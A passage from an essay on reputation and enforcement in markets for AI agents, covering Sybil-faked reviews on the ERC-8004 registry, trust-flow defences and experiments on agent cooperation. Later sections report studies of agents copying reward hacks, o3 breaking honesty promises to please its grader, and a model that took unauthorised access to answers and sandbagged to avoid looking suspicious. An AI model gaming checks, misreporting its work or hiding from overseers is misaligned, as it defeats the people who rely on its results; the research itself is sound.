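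The test shows that wallets share a source of money, but this doesn't prove that one person controls them. Customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from its account without knowing each other. The researchers leave out funding from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, which this rule doesn't exclude. The test can also miss real Sybils, since a careful operator could fund each wallet from a different source. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns, and the percentages are best read as equally tentative.

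Wallets' behaviour can greatly strengthen the case that they are coordinated. On Base, one account used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. Eighty strangers would be very unlikely to do that by chance. The basic funding rule would have skipped these wallets because their money came through a contract.

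Even proof that reviewers coordinated wouldn't show that they meant to inflate the ratings. Where agents had both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. There, one group of 20 wallets wrote 21,863 records, nearly three quarters of them with a score of 70. The records could come from automated testing or an attempt to make the registry look busy. The findings about missing evidence and low fees don't depend on the funding test, and they alone make the raw scores unsafe to rely on.

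### Why a better formula isn't enough

John Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources. For example, if a system requires each member to solve a hard puzzle, a member with a hundred times the computing power of the others could pass as a hundred members.

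Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman applied this to scores in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). They call a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and how, so that renaming the participants wouldn't change their scores. The mean, the median and the beta rule are all symmetric. Cheng and Friedman proved that a symmetric function can resist Sybil attacks only if it gives everyone the same score.

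In the proof, an attacker copies a whole market. Suppose the best-rated agent owes its position to hundreds of reviewers, who have themselves reviewed other agents. The attacker creates a fake identity for every member of the market and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the originals did. The two patterns of ratings are identical, so the function has to give the copy of the best agent the same score as the original. Giving more weight to well-regarded reviewers doesn't help, because the attacker has copied their good reputations too.

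The proof assumes that identities and ratings are free, which is nearly true here. At the median fee, copying all 122,798 feedback records on Base would cost about $330. Scoring services can look for signals that are harder to copy, such as a wallet's age. Quicknode's explorer gives less weight to wallets with little history, although an attacker could create wallets now and use them in a year.

The solution is to give up symmetry and measure trust from a party the customer already knows. Suppose a hotel group would trust a wholesaler with up to $5,000, and the wholesaler would trust the kitchen agent with up to $1,000. If no other chain of trust connects the hotel group to the agent, the hotel group can trust the agent with up to $1,000, the smaller of the two amounts. The agent's operator could create 10,000 fake customers who each vouch for the agent for a million dollars, but the limit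 would stay at $1,000 because neither the hotel group nor the wholesaler trusts the fake customers.

When many routes connect two parties, the limit is the maximum flow, which is the most that can pass from one to the other without exceeding the amount on any link. Each customer starts from different acquaintances, so an agent no longer has one public score. An honest newcomer that nobody in the network knows gets a limit of zero, so protection against cheats again puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

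### Putting a limit on trust

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses such a network to decide which payments can go ahead. If the hotel group pays the kitchen agent $600, a smart contract sends the money and reserves $600 of trust on every link along the route. Only $400 then remains on the wholesaler's link to the agent. Good or neutral feedback from the hotel group releases the $600 for later payments. Bad feedback uses it up permanently, so a breach reduces the business the agent can accept.

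At any moment, the amount honest customers have at risk with dishonest providers cannot exceed the total trust that honest parties have extended to those providers. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within this limit. An operator could still behave well until customers extended it more trust and then steal up to the new limit, but it couldn't raise the limit by reviewing itself.

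The design also lets a malicious buyer send payments through the wholesaler and complain about each one, which would use up trust that honest customers need. To get a route into the honest part of the network, the buyer must first pay honest providers and give them good feedback, and AgentValve limits the number of links in a route. If the maximum is six, each dollar the buyer has paid to honest providers can destroy at most five dollars of trust between honest parties.

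Zhang and colleagues put the cost of approving a common payment on Ethereum at $0.04 to $0.21. That is negligible for a $2,000 deposit, but it could exceed the value of many of today's agent payments. The 11.64 million x402 payments that Jin and colleagues examined on Base averaged about 5.5 cents.

Someone also has to choose which parties to trust at the start. In AgentValve, these parties are assumed to be honest, and a new provider pays one of them a fee for its first link. Whoever picks them has much of the power that an open registry was supposed to take away from platforms.

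In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rate a provider by tracing past payments outward from the providers and buyers a customer already has reason to trust. Their data cover 66 million agent transactions over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends providers used by similar buyers. An attacker would still profit if the false ratings brought in more than they cost.

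### Requiring proof of a purchase

A simpler remedy is to accept feedback only from paying customers. The standard lets reviewers attach proof of payment, but nobody has to check it. On Base, flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the records with claimed proof of payment, the same share as for records with no evidence.

Checking the payment would stop reviewers from inventing purchases, but an operator can buy from its own agent. It could send $100 from a new wallet to the kitchen agent, post a review, and pass the same $100 to the next wallet. Scores based on completed escrow jobs could be faked the same way. A developer in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, argues that nobody can fake such a score because every job is a recorded transaction, but the customer and the agent in a real transaction could still be the same party.

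Fake purchases become expensive only if the operator doesn't get all of the money back. If a marketplace kept 2% of each payment, 49 fake purchases of $100 would cost the operator $98. That is far more than 13 cents, but still little to spend on hiding the theft of a $2,000 refund. The marketplace would have to keep about $41 of each purchase for the cover-up to cost as much as the theft brought in, and honest customers would pay that fee too.

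Requiring proof of purchase creates other problems. Another developer in the thread describes companies that pay through a custodian, which signs with its own key, so the payment history builds up under the custodian's name. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) warns that ERC-8004 creates a permanent public map of who deals with whom. A restaurant, for example, may not want competitors to see every supplier it uses. The requirement would also exclude feedback from witnesses who aren't customers, such as a supplier who saw the agent take a bribe.

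Some services require less. A broker run by HOL requires a real chat session with the agent, with a minimum number of messages, before it will submit a review. An operator could easily write a script to hold such chats with its own agent.

Badly chosen scoring rules can reward fake reviews. The scoring service described in *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* halves an agent's score if it has only one review and counts the score in full only once the agent has 1,024. This keeps customers from judging an agent on too little evidence, but an operator could post 1,024 fake reviews for less than $3 at Base's median fee.

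### Verified reviewers and closed platforms

Limiting each reviewer's influence works only if one person can't pose as many reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit of one rating per wallet would stop that, but the reviewer could get around it by opening more wallets. Xiong and colleagues suggest applying the limit to each verified identity or to each group of wallets with a common funder. Grouping by funder would treat unrelated people as one reviewer if the same exchange had funded their wallets.

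Verified identity raises the cost of a fake review from a fraction of a cent to the price of borrowing or buying someone's identity. If that price were $20, the 49 reviews that hid the missing refund would cost $980. ACTA proposes credentials that would let reviewers prove a fact, such as being a real person, without revealing who they are. Somebody still has to issue the credentials, which brings back the central authority in Douceur's result. A careless or corrupt issuer could create thousands of Sybils, and people without accepted documents might be unable to leave reviews.

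A closed platform can police fake feedback more easily than an open registry because it handles the payments and so knows who bought what. It can also charge fees, demand identification, investigate complaints, ban accounts and keep its detection methods secret. But customers have to trust the platform, which earns money from the agents it rates. Quicknode points out that the owner of a private database can add good reviews or delete bad ones, whereas anyone can see the full history on a blockchain.

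In principle, an open record also lets an agent take its reputation elsewhere, whereas a platform can prevent this. So far the open registries haven't made reputation portable. Xiong and colleagues studied 159 agents that had reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between their scores on the two chains.

A platform could combine the two approaches by confirming that a reviewer had bought something, charging a fee that makes fake purchases expensive, and then publishing the review on a blockchain. The platform could still refuse to publish a complaint, but it couldn't quietly delete one after publishing it.

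## How language-model agents behave when their reputation is at stake

Even if the kitchen agent's record is accurate and nobody can fake it, the record still has to affect what the agent does. A common objection is that it can't. Once a company has released a language model, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts to shape its output) normally stay fixed. A human trader who loses customers after cheating remembers the loss, but a bad review doesn't change the agent's model, and the operator can erase any notes the agent kept. Hu and colleagues have this in mind when they list suffering from a bad reputation among their eight preconditions.

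The objection is right that a bad review doesn't change a model by itself. But deterrence depends on what someone expects to happen, and a driver who has never had a parking fine may still pay because of a sign. A record can change an agent's conduct in four ways:

- The model can reason about its reputation while it works. If the text it reads includes its record, or explains that future customers will hear what it did, its output can change while its weights stay the same.
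- A developer can train the model on outcomes such as ratings and repeat orders, so that the next version behaves differently.
- Customers can choose the agents that behave well, which then do more of the work even if no individual agent changes.
- An operator that is losing business can change the agent's configuration.

Erasing the agent's memory doesn't necessarily block any of these, because the record survives and the platform can show it to the agent at the start of each job.

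### Helping those who have helped others

Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others. It can keep strangers cooperating even if they never meet again, because someone else returns the favour.

Suppose each agent in a large market has one chance to help a stranger and needs help once from a different stranger. Helping costs $20 and is worth $100 to whoever receives it. Agents help everyone except those they know to be cheats. An agent that helps ends up with $80. A cheat pays nothing and still gets $100 from anyone who doesn't recognise it. If there is a 10% chance that a potential helper knows the cheat's reputation, the cheat gets $90 on average and does better than the honest agent. If the chance is 30%, it gets only $70. The two are equal at 20%, which is the cost divided by the benefit. In general, helping pays if

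chance of knowing a partner's reputation > cost ÷ benefit

This condition goes back to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1998 work. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar one for a game that goes on forever, in which everyone learns what each player did and players take turns giving and receiving help. Cooperation is possible if the discount factor is at least cost ÷ benefit. A player that helps bears the cost now to protect the benefit it hopes to receive next round, so the discounted benefit must be at least as large as the cost. Universal cheating is also stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to help.

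Judging what an agent did sometimes requires knowing the reputation of whoever it dealt with. Suppose a supplier refuses to deal with a purchasing agent that has kept its customers' deposits. If refusing hurts the supplier's reputation, the supplier has a reason to deal with the cheat. Under all four rules below, an agent earns a good reputation by helping someone with a good reputation, and a bad one by refusing to help them. The rules differ only in how they treat dealings with someone who has a bad reputation.

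| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Cooperation when everyone shares the same view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The cooperation figures come from Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They simulated a population of 100 in which the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, and people tended to copy the strategies that earned the most. Shunning produces the least cooperation because anyone who deals with a disreputable person gets a bad reputation, whether or not they help, so bad reputations spread.

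Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge people in 43,200 short scenes. Nearly all the models agreed about how people should treat those with good reputations. Most approved of helping people with bad reputations, but the models disagreed about refusing to help them. Their judgments mostly fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

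That model's rule, stern judging, produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same view of each person, but almost none when people formed their own views. If observers disagree about who is a cheat, a justified refusal can look unjustified to some of them, and stern judging then gives the refuser a bad reputation too. Image scoring avoids this because it ignores the recipient's reputation. A market with a shared register can therefore use a stricter rule than one in which each agent keeps private notes. Asking the tested models to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, which isn't the best rule for a shared register. The 21 models are now old, so current ones may judge differently.

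### What agents do when others will hear about it

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early test of reputation among language-model agents in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). The agents played a game in which they could donate to one another and had information about others' past dealings. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the game had a fixed end, so a purely self-interested agent had no reason to donate. Later experiments better separate the effect of reputation from a general tendency to be generous.

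In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2026), Ren, Fu and colleagues tested RepuNet, the reputation system that Hu and colleagues discuss. They used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, and described some as caring about the group and others as self-interested. After each dealing, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and of its own standing, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip, and form or cut links with other agents.

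The agents faced three situations. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each side earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving scheme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee could divide it as agreed or break the agreement. The table gives cooperation rates in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

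| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The investment game is closest to the kitchen agent's position, since the trustee holds someone else's money. The difference between 98% and 17% has several possible causes. Agents may have behaved better to protect their reputations, or cooperative agents may have accounted for a larger share of the dealings once others cut their links with cheats. Asking an agent to write down how others see it may also encourage it to behave well, even if nobody reads the answer.

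About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, unlike typical human gossip. A restaurant that relied on agents like these to warn it about suppliers might hear very little about the bad ones.

Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether agents respond to the prospect of a bad reputation. They told agents to pursue their own long-term gain in a donation game where no pair met twice. In one version, only the two partners knew whether the donor had helped. In the other, the recipient also posted a public message about the donor, in one of five tones. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

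| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped when its conduct stayed private and always helped when others would hear about it, with the same weights in both cases. This is good evidence that deterrence can work on a model with fixed weights. However, each setting had only five runs, and the results for Qwen3-235B and Gemini varied widely between runs.

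When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as the theory predicts for self-interested players. They also helped less when the researchers lowered the discount factor. Both results suggest that these models were responding to the incentive, and that gossip didn't work simply by making them think about being nice. Some of the chat models cooperated even when it wasn't in their interest.

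The agents also dealt fairly well with cheats. As gossip spread about a player that always defected, they helped it less and less. When two players defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else, agents built on most of the models still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1 and didn't establish what the numbers meant. A complaint that explains what an agent did may therefore influence other agents more than a star rating.

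A model that keeps to norms only because of its reputation is risky to deal with near the end of a relationship, and models differ a lot in how they behave then. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three reasoning models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. In the last round against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if it had a bad one.

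The same experiment tested whether models treat partners differently based on reputation, which indirect reciprocity requires. The reasoning models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive. The partner's behaviour mattered far more. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones. De Melo and colleagues told the models that the reputations came from a questionnaire, so a record of past dealings might influence them more.

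### When buyers don't punish

Reputation can't keep a seller honest if buyers ignore what they know about that seller. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market in which four sellers competed for four buyers over 16 rounds, with GPT-5.1 acting as every buyer and seller. Each buyer had a large or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. An expensive treatment solved either problem, but a cheap one solved only the small problem. A seller could therefore give the cheap treatment to a buyer who needed the expensive one and charge the higher price.

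Sellers planned to do this nearly all the time, whether the researchers told them to maximise their own earnings or gave them no goal. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had only small effects on honesty. When sellers were told to maximise their earnings, buyers earned less in total with identifiable sellers ($55) than with anonymous ones ($160), and less than the roughly $102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated goal, buyers earned more with identifiable sellers ($184) than with anonymous ones ($103).

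Erlei and Meub blame the buyers, who kept returning to dishonest sellers as long as prices were low. The result suggests that purchasing agents could weaken suppliers' reason to be honest, as restaurants do when they always choose the lowest fee. It doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would ignore a public record that lost it business, because buyers could learn only from their own experience and everyone knew that the market would close after round 16. Standard theory predicts that reputation won't help in those conditions.

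Changing the sellers' instructions had a much larger effect. Sellers told to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer rarely gave too little treatment, though they often gave too much. Sellers told to maximise the total earnings of both sides were also honest, but they set prices so low that they lost money. An operator that loses customers because its agent cheats could quickly change the agent's instructions in a similar way, but it will do so only if honest work is profitable enough.

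How a model learns about a penalty also seems to matter. In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, merchants invented product features when lying had no penalty and showed more restraint when it lost them sales. Stating the same incentive in the prompt didn't have this effect. The merchants needed to experience the penalty and then complete a step in which they reasoned about correcting their own claims, and even this worked better for some models than others. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' agents responded to gossip from the start, perhaps because their instructions told them to think about long-term gain. An operator might get a better response by showing the kitchen agent which orders it lost because of the last complaint about it than by warning it that complaints are bad for business.

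### Training on the consequences

Training could make a model protect its reputation even when the prompt doesn't tell it to. But reputational consequences are hard to learn from because they arrive late and through other people. If an agent selling kitchen equipment recommends a bad oven in March, the restaurant may complain in April, and another restaurant may buy elsewhere in June after hearing about it. Training has to connect the lost order in June to the advice in March.

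Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. They trained one small neural network, which wasn't a language model, to play a donation game against opponents with fixed strategies. One opponent gave more when both it and its partner had good reputations, and another never gave anything, so the best strategy was to be generous only to some opponents. Two standard learning methods instead settled on giving almost nothing to anyone, which saved money immediately but lost future donations.

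In the researchers' own method, the learner first estimates, from behaviour it can observe, how each opponent responds to reputations. It then uses these estimates to calculate how a small change in its conduct would alter its reputation, how others would react, and what it would later receive. The learner earned 99% of a full-cooperation benchmark with this method. The figure fell to 79% when each pair met only once, so that reputation was the only link between them.

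Training adjusted both the learner's donations and its ratings of other players to increase its earnings. In a version based on the prisoner's dilemma, the learner also learned to exploit partners in good standing for the highest payoff. Training an agent on the rewards of a good reputation can therefore teach it to cheat whenever its reputation would still be good enough afterward. The experiment had a single learner and fixed opponents. If every agent in a market were learning, each one's estimates of the others could soon be out of date.

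### How people treat agents over repeated dealings

When the customers are people, the incentive depends on whether those people reward good agents and leave bad ones. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 975 participants chose partners from a mix of humans and bots. When people knew which partners were bots, they chose the bots less often at first, but the bots gradually outcompeted the humans. This kind of selection rewards good conduct even if the bots don't learn.

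However, people may be less willing to punish an agent than a human. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found that participants in repeated trust games trusted AI more over time and tolerated more uncooperative behaviour from it.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, observed something similar in a laboratory experiment with 234 people. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 or another person, and the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Without communication, people cooperated with the AI 49% of the time. A single chat before play raised this to 84%.

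When participants could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a human, used by an estimated 40% of participants, was to copy the other player's last move, which punishes each defection. Against the AI, the most common strategy was to always cooperate, used by an estimated 40%, compared with 15% against a human. The AI rarely defected first, so most participants never had to decide whether to punish it, and the estimates can't reliably separate those who would have forgiven a defection from those who never faced one. Across the experiment, though, participants who had threatened to punish a defection did so only about half the time.

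The participants learned from their own dealings with GPT-5.2, and a public record could make them stricter or more forgiving. If restaurants are as lenient as the participants seem to have been, the kitchen agent's operator could lose fewer customers after a breach than a human broker would.

### When a record of cheating teaches others to cheat

Publishing a breach is supposed to discourage others from repeating it, but it also shows them that someone did it and sometimes how. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it.

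Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared file of their teammates' work, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the file that was nearly always labelled "rejected". One explanation is that agents learned from a teammate's cheat how to pass the faulty test, which honest code always failed.

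Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One cheat planted by the researcher was enough to start it. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results are a serious warning for anyone who plans to publish detailed records of agents' breaches, but they don't show that sanctions fail, because the agents saw only labels and the file didn't show any cheat losing work or money. A record could list the breach and its penalty but omit details that would help someone repeat it. For example, other purchasing agents could learn that the kitchen agent took a bribe and lost 40 customers, but not how it hid the payment.

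Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection labels. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then still cheated after one warning. It is therefore safer to warn agents about a loophole before the system accepts the first cheat.

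Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Erasing an agent's memory, which the objection treats as a weakness, reduced later cheating in this case. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

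### Serving whoever keeps the record

Vaid's team added a sentence to some agents' instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone with an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

An agent that cares about its reputation could likewise work out what the record-keeper rewards and do that, even if the norm requires something else. Suppose a platform counts only complaints that arrive within 30 days of delivery. The kitchen agent could then protect its score while recommending an oven that is likely to fail after two months. If the platform also earns commission from certain suppliers and gives higher scores to agents that use them, the agent could earn an excellent record by sending restaurants to those suppliers against the restaurants'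 interests.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training can push a model in this direction. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automated grader scores a model's work, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

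The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The second copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If a model acted only on what its developers wanted, the first copy should have kept the promise more often.

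The later version of o3 did the opposite. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader preferred. A released model with safety training may behave better, but Højmark and colleagues argue that such training may not remove the tendency, because a model that tries to please its grader can score as well as one that shares its developers' goals.

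They use "grader" broadly enough to include a system that monitors an agent after release, so a platform's rating system could count as one. They also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos. The model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A purchasing agent that could reason like this might include a few late deliveries in a record that would otherwise look suspiciously good.

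Reputation can deter an agent only if the agent considers how others will judge it, so sensitivity to the record-keeper isn't a fault in itself. The danger comes from the gap between what earns a good record and what the norm requires. A platform can narrow the gap by checking some orders at random long after delivery and by not letting anyone who profits from the agent's choices set its score. It could also test whether the agent behaves differently when it believes the platform won't count something towards its score, but the agent may recognise such a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user.

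### Open entry, high stakes and changing configurations

These incentives would be much harder to sustain in real markets than in the experiments. Ren and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tracked agents under fixed identities, so even those that lied and defected couldn't return under new names. In the earlier example, helping was the better strategy because the chance of recognising a cheat was 30%, above the 20% threshold. If half the cheats that others would have recognised changed their names, the chance would fall to 15%, and cheating would again be the better strategy.

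The stakes were also low and constant. Every decision in the donation game had the same cost and benefit, so no agent could build a good record on small favours and then cheat on a large one. The agents played for points or simulated money. An agent that protects its reputation when cheating would gain it a few points may not do so when the stakes are as high as in the $50,000 hotel order.

These experiments tested whether an agent with a stable configuration would respond to its reputation, but an operator can change the configuration between orders, which can greatly change how the agent behaves. When both versions of o3 believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the earlier one broke its promise 40% of the time and the later one 87%. Anyone relying on the earlier version's record would have had no warning of the change.

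## Obeying court orders

A court has ordered the kitchen agent's operator to refund $2,000 for the oven that never arrived. If the operator lives nearby and has a bank account, the court can take the money. If the operator lives abroad or keeps its money out of the court's reach, enforcing the order may cost more than $2,000. The operator will then pay only if refusing would cost it more, for example because other restaurants would hear about the refusal and stop doing business with it.

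### How a judgment can work without police

Medieval merchants had a similar problem, because a merchant could sell poor goods at a fair and leave before the buyer noticed. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a private judge could get such merchants to pay without the power to arrest them or seize their goods.

In the model, traders meet a partner every period and never meet the same one twice. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, both earn nothing. Mutual cheating can also stand for refusing to trade. Traders can't see what their partners did before, so without a judge they all cheat.

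With a judge, each period has six steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim of cheating can complain at a cost of C, but only if it paid for the check in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards an amount J if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs it f(J), which may be more than J because moving or selling assets can waste part of their value.
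6. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records the debt. Later traders who check will find it and refuse to trade.

Checking a partner's record helps to deter cheats, but most of the benefit goes to other traders, so each trader would be tempted to skip the check and save the fee. The rule in step 3 gives traders a reason of their own to check. They also have a selfish reason to turn away a partner with an unpaid judgment, because that partner has no future trade to protect and will cheat them too.

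### When the loser will pay

Milgrom and colleagues show that traders will be honest, complain when cheated and pay what they owe if

(1 − Q) × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

Here δ is the discount factor. The left side is the value of future trade after paying for the checks, and a cheat will pay the award only if doing so costs it no more than that value. The award must also cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, and cover the victim's cost of complaining.

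In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade earns 1, cheating earns 7, a check costs ⅓, and complaining costs 3. Half of any money paid after a judgment is lost, so the cheat must pay 6 for the victim to receive 3. The 6 cancels the extra profit from cheating, and the 3 just covers the cost of complaining. Each future trade is worth ⅔ after the cost of the check, so with a discount factor of 0.9, all future trade is worth ⅔ × 9, or 6, and the cheat is just willing to pay.

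Under the ordinary payoff condition, the kitchen agent's operator would pay the $2,000 rather than lose all its customers, because its future fees are worth $9,800. It would still pay if only 21% of its trade came from restaurants that check for unpaid court orders. Taking a new name wouldn't help even if the operator won back half its trade at once, because it would lose $4,900 to save $2,000.

An order to return the hotel group's $50,000 is different, because that sum exceeds the value of all the operator's future trade. Milgrom and colleagues note that judges at the medieval fairs of Champagne had to keep awards below the value of attending future fairs, or merchants would have disappeared instead of paying.

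### A judge who demands bribes

A judge whose reports can ruin a trader can also abuse that power. In an extension of the model, the judge threatens to falsely report that an honest trader has an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. Traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time, so they refuse and sit out one period. The judge then loses its fee and gains nothing, so it has no reason to make the threat.

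Refusing is the better choice for any size of bribe only if

α ≤ Q + (1 − Q) × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

In the example above, the right side is 6.33 and α is 7, so the condition fails. A trader would do better to pay a small bribe, cheat its partner and never trade again. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to about 0.91 would satisfy the condition. Traders therefore need to value the future slightly more to resist a corrupt judge than to obey an honest one.

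Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest problem would be stopping debtors from bribing the judge to hide their debts, and they left it unsolved. A modern court could sign its orders digitally, so that a restaurant could publish any order the register left out.

The model shows that such a system could work, but it may not describe what happened at the fairs. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public institutions enforced contracts there.

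### How diamond dealers made each other pay

The diamond trade offers better evidence that merchants can enforce judgments by excluding those who don't pay. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, which had 2,000 members. Members had to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators, and could be fined or expelled for going to court instead. They brought about 150 disputes a year and settled most of them before a ruling. The arbitrators had to rule within ten days of a hearing, whereas a New York court could take up to three years.

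If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the dispute secret. If the loser hadn't complied after ten working days, the club displayed the decision with the loser's picture and told the other exchanges in a worldwide federation of 20. Each exchange had agreed to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed.

Exclusion was a serious threat because dealers depended on each other for stones and credit. Starting again was also slow, because applicants needed two years in the industry, joined a waiting list in most years, and spent two more years on probation. Many dealers belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish community, and the arbitrators sometimes turned to rabbinical courts, which could ban a person from that community. A winner could also ask a state court to confirm an award, and the loser then owed an extra 15% for legal expenses.

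An expelled dealer had nothing left to lose by fighting the club in court, so the arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. Restaurants would do well to copy this by refusing to deal with the kitchen agent until its operator pays, rather than permanently.

The club couldn't exclude people for any reason it liked. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, who hadn't broken any contracts. The official reason was that he had insulted the industry in the press, but according to Bernstein the real reason was that the club opposed the diamond price list he published. Rapaport challenged the expulsion, returned under a settlement and later became one of the club's arbitrators. Bernstein concludes that the industry's norms work only when they capture information the market values. Restaurants would similarly ignore a register that blacklisted an agent for undercutting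 its rivals.

Markets for AI agents have few of these social ties, and many let newcomers in immediately. But the club's rule for visitors could help. An out-of-town dealer needed a member to introduce it and take full financial responsibility for its dealings on the premises, in return for 1% of every sale. An established operator could vouch for a new agent on similar terms, so restaurants wouldn't have to make every honest newcomer wait.

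### What a record of compliance should contain

The club's secrecy encouraged losers to pay, but it also hid the evidence that they had done so. A register for agents could publish the fact that an operator obeyed an order without revealing what the dispute was about. An entry for the missing oven might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Refund $2,000, with the case number and the court's digital signature | Others can check that the order is real |
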